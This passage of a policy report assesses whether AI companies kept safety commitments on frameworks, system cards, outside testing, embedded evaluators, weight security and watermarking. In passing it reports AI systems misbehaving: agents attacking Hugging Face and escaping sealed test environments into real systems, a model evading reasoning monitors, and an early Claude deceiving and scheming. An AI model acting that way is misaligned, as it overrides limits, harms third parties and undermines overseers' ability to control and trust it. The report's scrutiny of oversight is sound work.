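Among the companies that missed the deadline, Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, while Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was still building competitive models. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu had no published framework as of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. It found the same of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but those two never signed the Seoul commitments.

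xAI published its draft on the day the summit opened. Besides the placeholders that Gallagher describes, the draft applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. The company also set itself a second deadline by promising a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May 2025, and xAI published the fuller framework on 20 August, the same day as the late card for Grok 4. A week later it released the coding model that failed the framework's honesty test, but that was a failure to follow the framework and doesn't affect the date of publication. A draft on time and a real framework six months later amount to a promise partly kept.

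### Timely reports can be thin

A company can meet every deadline with a document that explains very little. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long and left out the results of the dangerous-capability tests in its own framework. Google added more detail in a longer version at the end of April. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a month later, ran to about 120 pages. Length is a crude measure, since a developer can hide a bad result in a long report, but six pages leave little room to describe test methods, which outsiders need to judge whether a reassuring result means anything.

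Developers also choose what to emphasise. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities, but their public reporting as a whole averaged only 64% in Wang and colleagues' scoring. A developer can use a card to reinterpret its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI relied on a statement in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to clarify when its framework requires extra safeguards. Readers learned of this narrower interpretation only when the company applied it.

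Frameworks have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. It found no procedure at xAI that links a failed test to a release decision. California's law may eventually raise the standard, but according to Ziosi and her co-authors, the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks need to be.

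### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The most serious recent complaint about content is that OpenAI left a promised assessment out of its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The company published the overview on time, on 3 September 2026, the day it began to release the model (OpenAI, 2026).

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's allegation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Each kind of risk is supposed to have tiers from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September.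 OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

The Midas Project's objection to the missing assessment is much stronger than its objection to the missing tier numbers, which is weak. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". That is close to a promise to publish a loss-of-control assessment. But OpenAI uses the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory,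 and never promises to publish a tier for each model. For manipulation, it defines no tiers and prefers to rely on monitoring after release. SB 53 strengthens the objection to the missing assessment, because it requires large developers to include in their reports a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks.

OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence in Astra's system card. It reported that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers instructed them to, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The ability to evade such monitoring reliably is one of the signs that a model has reached tier 2 for loss of control. Readers can tell that Astra has at least some of that ability, but not whether OpenAI thinks it has reached tier 2. For each of the three releases,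 OpenAI partly kept its promise to publish details of the assessments.

California has not announced any action over the missing assessments, and only its attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into a different matter, the cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

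The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents. In a statement to CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson called the company's effort to understand such behaviour "extensive and transparent" and objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found. If the state's figure is right, a published assessment would have been most useful in the loss-of-control category.

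### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report with each significant model (White House signatories in the table above) | 17 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety framework by the Paris summit (original Seoul signatories) | 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Details of risk assessments at launch (OpenAI's 2026 framework) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first row leaves out xAI's three releases, because the company never made the promise, and GPT-4.1, because the promise probably didn't cover it. Developers fully kept the promise for 82% of the remaining releases, or 78% if GPT-4.1 counts as a breach. Anthropic kept it for five of five releases, Meta for one of one, OpenAI for five of six and Google for three of five. Anthropic's record is the best of the four, though it covers only five releases.

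Companies kept the Seoul promise at a lower rate, 56%, but most of the failures came from companies that were not at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all met the deadline, and xAI met it with a draft. The third row is based on one company and one dispute, and a regulator who interpreted OpenAI's qualifiers more strictly could count the commitment as broken on all three occasions.

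## Letting outsiders test models before release

Outside testing before release supplements the developer's own system card and may reveal dangers that the company's staff missed. The public can usually learn whether a test took place, because developers like to mention it, but it is much harder to find out how much time and access the testers had and whether their findings could have delayed the launch.

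### What the promises leave open

The White House promise of red-teaming "drawing on independent domain experts" did not specify what access the experts would get or how long testing would last. The chair's statement from the Bletchley summit, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker still. In it, governments and nine AI companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company committed to hand over a particular model by a particular date. The UK Government still presented the outcome as a move away from leaving judgements about safety solely to the companies.

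Later agreements named the testers but set few terms for testing. In August 2024 the US institute that later became CAISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". It did not announce a minimum testing period or a level of access. The British government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each company decide what is appropriate.

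A developer could satisfy all of these texts by giving a tester one afternoon with a heavily filtered model just before launch and then ignoring the tester's findings.

The newer legal texts are more exact in places. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate time and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may skip this step if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. California only requires large developers to summarise how much outside evaluators took part, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework rather than test each model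 before release.

### How a test runs

The best public evidence on the terms of testing is the institute's survey for its summer 2026 index. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing. Anthropic answered two of the seven questions on the subject and Meta answered three, so only OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their terms in full. The answers cover GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

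The version of a model that a developer gives outside testers may not be the one it later releases. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of GPT-5.5 and then the candidates for launch. The UK AISI tested pre-release checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7. If the developer keeps training after the test, the results may no longer apply to the released model. METR's predecessor had already raised this problem with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes its conclusion that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and letting the testers fine-tune it themselves.

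The developer also decides which safeguards to leave on. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn that its safeguards worked that time, but very little about what it could do without them. OpenAI and Meta gave at least some testers a "helpful-only" model, without the training and filters that make it refuse. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. No company reported letting testers fine-tune the model or examine its weights and internal activations, although the survey listed both as options.

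OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks. Anthropic and Meta gave no figure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also capped how many requests testers could send, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers. Caps can hinder testers who need thousands of attempts to catch a rare failure.

Developers usually control what the public reads about these tests. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary and has the final say on its content. Anthropic lets testers publish after it has reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about their work on the released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before release. This control doesn't always distort the findings. OpenAI pointed to a report in which METR wrote that the company's review had not changed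 METR's conclusions. Some of the secrecy comes from the testers, since the UK AISI and CAISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

No developer described giving testers a right to delay a launch. A company may postpone a release because of what testers find, but the company makes that decision. The tests also provide limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

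### From informal pilots to routine tests

Outside testing was rare when developers first made their promises. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR, then a group of 20 people, was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and asked for formal commitments on access. In April 2024, about six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given the British institute early access to their models.

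The companies' internal schedules also left little time for outside testing. Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

By 2026 the leading American developers routinely arranged some outside testing. The table covers the flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's summer index whose developers had signed the Seoul commitments, which affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice. The institute chose the models without regard to whether outsiders had tested them, so the list is not biased towards successes or failures.

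| Model | Outside testers before release | Longest access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and two others | 2–3 weeks | OpenAI; testers with its approval |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Anthropic; testers after its review |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2–3 weeks | Google DeepMind |
| Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Not stated | Meta; testers' rights not stated |
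| Grok 4.1 | None mentioned | – | – |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | None | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | – | – |

The number of testers is a poor measure of their independence. Meta named Scale AI when the institute asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, although Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. OpenAI listed only the UK AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, and Google DeepMind pays its testers. Both companies said that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but uses free model access provided by the companies.

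The timing of the tests is a more serious weakness. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after staff across the company had begun using it, whereas Meta's testers finished before broad internal use. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage during internal use, so testing that ends just before the public launch is too late to address this risk. OpenAI made a similar point about the risk of internal use in its survey answers, and in July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

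Early testing can affect a release. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived and schemed so often. Anthropic traced much of the behaviour to a fault in training, changed the model and released a later version. The warning came early enough to be useful, but Anthropic alone decided when it had solved the problem.

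METR has since tested two newer models before release, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, according to its list of publications. Its reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports come after release. It published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model's launch. METR has seen a good deal of private evidence for these reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists both five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review published after launch can't affect that launch, but it can still correct the company's reasoning before its next model.

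Testers' own lack of capacity also limits how much outside testing happens. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly for this reason.

### When testing itself caused harm

Outside tests can also be dangerous. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026 and later resumed them.

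The halt reduced outside scrutiny of the ability that had caused the trouble, but continuing in poorly isolated test environments would have put bystanders at risk. The halt itself didn't break a commitment, because Anthropic had never promised uninterrupted testing. It would have led to a breach only if the company had released a major model that no outside expert had examined.

### Evaluators inside the companies

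In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. These "embedded" evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, talk to staff, and examine decisions that testing the finished model would not reveal.

Evaluators' right to publish soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks as saying that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this account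 didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

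Anthropic's other evaluators work under different terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower assignment and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard Faculty is a poor choice, and the case for counting Anthropic's pledge as kept depends on METR.

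On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will place a team of six at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

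This is far more access than a two-week test of a finished model allows, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

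The terms on publication are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions and report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm information, which are useful protections against silent censorship. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), points to the larger gap that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

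OpenAI also fired three safety researchers in the weeks after the pledge. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem, even if the contract allows it.

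The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why time and access matter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had two days on site at first and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

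### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Unverifiable | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release (the seven flagship models above) | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Employee-like access for embedded evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026 (Accord signatories) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

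The first row records only whether outsiders tested the model at all. The commitment counts as broken for Z.ai's GLM-5 because the company said it had commissioned no external tests. It is unverifiable for Grok 4.1 and Mistral Large 3 because neither developer has said whether outsiders tested its model. Z.ai and Mistral could both reply that the Seoul commitments cover only models that match the most advanced ones, and that theirs did not.

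Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their promise to let outsiders test models before release. If they had promised to finish outside tests before broad internal use, only Meta would clearly have kept the promise, because OpenAI finished afterwards and Anthropic and Google didn't state the order. If they had promised to let testers publish pre-release findings without company review or approval, none of the four could show that it had kept the promise.

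OpenAI's embedded-evaluator pledge counts as partly kept because outsiders have begun work inside the company and OpenAI calls this a first phase. It could count as broken under a stricter standard, since OpenAI's main promise was employee-like access.

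## Protecting model weights from theft

Tests and safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Stealing a model also costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. The study put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

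In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks seem to have come from people with permission to use the weights rather than from hackers.

### What developers promised

The promise developers made to the White House, which includes cybersecurity, insider-threat detection and limited staff access, covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so Meta did not break it by publishing the weights of its Llama models. The promise also sets no standard of protection, so a company that could stop only amateurs could claim to have kept it, as could one able to hold off a foreign intelligence service.

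Safety frameworks are more specific because they tie the strength of the protection to how dangerous the model is. RAND's study provides a common scale for that protection, with five security levels defined by the attackers each should stop. For the study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees.

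| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
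| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state concentrating on one company |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers and logs sensitive access. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3 staff can reach the weights only through restricted software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the system, so smuggling out a frontier model's terabytes of weights would take a long time.

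RAND offered the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard, so there is no agreed test for whether a company has reached SL3. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to write formal requirements for the highest level.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic has published more about weight security than most developers. In *Frontier Model Security*, the company recommended that labs secure frontier models "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", and acknowledged that it was still putting its own recommendations into practice.

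Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made protecting model weights from theft a conditional promise with several levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the ASL-2 standard covers opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and the ASL-3 standard covers sophisticated non-state attackers. These correspond roughly to RAND's SL2 and SL3. The policy required ASL-3 once a model reached certain capability thresholds, or if Anthropic could not yet show that the model was far enough below them. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025.

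Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed what the standard covered. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under pressure from a foreign government, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and recorded it on its public list of policy changes.

Critics disagreed that the change was minor. They read the new exclusion as covering any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant or how many employees could use them, so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. The critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the original one in time.

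Anthropic's reason was that theft adds little to the dangers that trigger ASL-3. One trigger is a model that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that could do a junior AI researcher's work, and Anthropic argued that the resulting risks don't depend on theft.

This argument has some force for the weapons threshold, since an amateur is unlikely to have an accomplice inside Anthropic. But an employee could steal the weights for money, and an amateur could then buy them or find them online, as anyone could with LLaMA. Excluding insiders also weakens the defence against outsiders, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Without those measures, ASL-3 is closer to SL2 than its description suggests.

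Protection against these insiders counts as withdrawn, because Anthropic dropped it before the first release to which ASL-3 applied. However, the policy took effect when Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which could have been before the release. If that happened before 14 May, the old wording applied, and Anthropic broke its promise unless temporary measures, such as deleting copies of the weights outside secure storage, met the stricter standard. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic reached that point or what measures it had in place.

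The rest of the standard is still in force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, lists ASL-3 security controls among the measures that Anthropic promises to maintain regardless of what its competitors do. But Anthropic turned some of its other promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI has become more open about its security. By the end of 2024 it had described a secure research environment and access controls, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a programme against insider threats. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions such a programme, along with monitoring and controls on data leaving its systems. The company now publicly claims to do all three things the White House promise requires.

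Google is clearer about which attackers it wants to stop. It matched capability thresholds with RAND security levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. But the levels were only recommendations, and Google did not state which one it had reached.

Meta's framework from the same month called for protection against theft at the higher risk levels, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This qualification matters more now that Meta keeps the weights of leading models such as Muse Spark private, instead of publishing the weights of its best models as it once did.

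In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. That level of security is close to RAND's SL3, but outsiders have no evidence for the claim beyond xAI's own statement.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hold security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors grant these after checking that a company has suitable controls and follows them. The audits mostly cover customer data and general security management, so a company can pass without showing that it could stop a criminal group or a dishonest researcher from stealing its weights.

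Even specialists have to guess how well developers protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker prefaced her estimate by saying the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that does this falls short of SL2.

### Which breaches involved weights

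None of these incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved a confirmed theft of weights, and several did not involve models. In June 2025, attackers took business contact details from a Google customer database hosted by Salesforce. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had obtained names and email addresses of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

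In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Although OpenAI was not the target, the attack showed that the company had failed to seal off a computing environment, something it must also do to protect weights.

Other incidents let outsiders use a restricted model without obtaining its weights. In 2025 an xAI employee published a key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query the company's private models.

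A more serious case involved Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to the model and shared it with a small group. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model raises AI security concerns* reported that Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. A developer can cut off this kind of access once it finds out, which it cannot do with stolen weights. But the incident is evidence that Anthropic did not adequately control access through its suppliers.

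In distillation, someone trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, copying some of its abilities without its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such campaigns, one of which used a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic attributed the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods of attack, but the White House promise concerns the weights themselves, so a successful distillation doesn't break it.

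The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that no theft took place. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, unlike the person who posted LLaMA online.

### Anthropic's new measures

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced new security measures, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents as voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposes. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to the essay as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

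Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing some third-party software with its own, which would reduce the risk of an attack through a supplier. These steps resemble measures at RAND's SL3 and SL4, but the public description is too general to assign them a level.

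Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, not counting the 5,087 vulnerabilities it found in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

The 18,000 issues Anthropic fixed show that its earlier security was weaker than it could have been, but they don't prove that it broke a promise. The White House signatories promised to protect their weights, not to have flawless software, and any large company has thousands of flaws. The number found also depends on how hard a company searches. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry, and a competitor that reported only 200 fixes might have searched less.

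Outsiders could judge earlier compliance only if they knew how many of the flaws were severe, how many could have helped an attacker reach the weights, and how long they had existed. One flaw that gave a criminal group a route to the weights would matter more than thousands of minor ones. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. His statement is reassuring only about thefts that Anthropic would have noticed.

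### Whether disclosure would help attackers

Developers have sound security reasons not to publish everything, but at least one company disclosed something about each part of the White House promise, so security teams evidently accept some disclosure.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of seventeen kinds of control that it planned for its ASL-3 security standard, many of which it already had. For example, access to the weights would be temporary and would require approval from more than one person. The list also includes fake model weights, planted to expose intruders. Anthropic left out sensitive details, so an attacker who reads the list learns that fake weights exist but not which ones are fake. The list was still on Anthropic's website in 2026.

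Anthropic argued in *Security controls including securing model weights* that sharing some of its security steps would advance public discussion of how labs can deploy models securely. The need for secrecy therefore justifies withholding technical details, but not concealing whether a company has an insider-threat programme or which attackers it aims to stop.

Disclosure of this kind still wouldn't show that the controls work. Anthropic described its list as non-binding, and staff can bypass controls that a company has on paper. An outside auditor could examine the systems in confidence and publish only a verdict, such as whether the company meets SL3. This would give the public far more information than a list of controls while revealing very little to attackers.

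### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Withdrawn | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security (White House signatories with weights to protect, to the end of 2024) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| ASL-3 protection against sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, May 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rest of the ASL-3 security standard (Anthropic, May 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

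The first row leaves out Palantir and counts each of the other companies once, because the promise applies continuously rather than on separate occasions such as releases. Five of the fifteen had published some evidence, which is why the average score from Wang and colleagues was 17% and not zero. Their compliance is still classed as unverifiable here because the evidence was the companies' own statements about systems that outsiders cannot inspect. A coder who accepted those statements could count the promise as partly kept by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

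## Watermarking AI-made content

Outsiders can check whether an image or recording carries a mark if someone gives them a tool to read it, but they can't inspect how a developer guards its model weights. The mark can be a watermark hidden in the content or signed provenance data attached to the file.

### What the promise covers

The White House signatories agreed to develop "robust mechanisms" of either kind for audio and visual content, along with tools to determine whether a piece of content came from their own systems. The promise does not cover text. In July 2023 an official said it "applies to audio and visual content", according to The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023).

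A company that leaves its AI-generated text unmarked does not break the detailed version of the commitment, which is a better guide to what the companies accepted than the looser summary quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. In that summary, the companies would ensure that users know "when content is AI generated". The same passage mentions that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and not released it, which would look like a breach under the summary.

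The promise is also narrow for images and audio. It exempts the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can easily distinguish from reality. It covers only systems introduced after a company develops a watermarking system, and it sets no deadline for developing one, so a company could postpone the duty by delaying that work.

OpenAI made a wider promise in 2026. Its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published on 11 June, backed the EU's new Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which OpenAI later signed. This code covers text and is separate from the EU code on general-purpose models. OpenAI withheld its text watermark two years before accepting the code, so withholding it did not break this promise either.

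### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes the source of the randomness. The best-known method is SynthID Text, from Google DeepMind.

*MirrorMark* (2026) describes the watermarking procedure. The system uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The system then draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so tokens the model would almost never use rarely become candidates. The candidates compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, with new scores each round. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and the last one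 left becomes the next token.

To check a passage, the detector uses the key to recompute each token's score, then averages the scores. It doesn't need the model. In ordinary text the average is what chance would produce, but in marked text it is higher because the system tended to choose high-scoring tokens.

One round with two candidates is enough to see the size of the effect. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as it is in the version that *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes, and a coin toss settles ties. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner therefore scores 1 with probability 0.75. If both draws produce the same token, it has no rival, and it scores 1 with probability 0.5. When *c* is the chance that both draws are the same token, the overall probability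 is

0.75 × (1 − *c*) + 0.5 × *c* = 0.75 − 0.25*c*.

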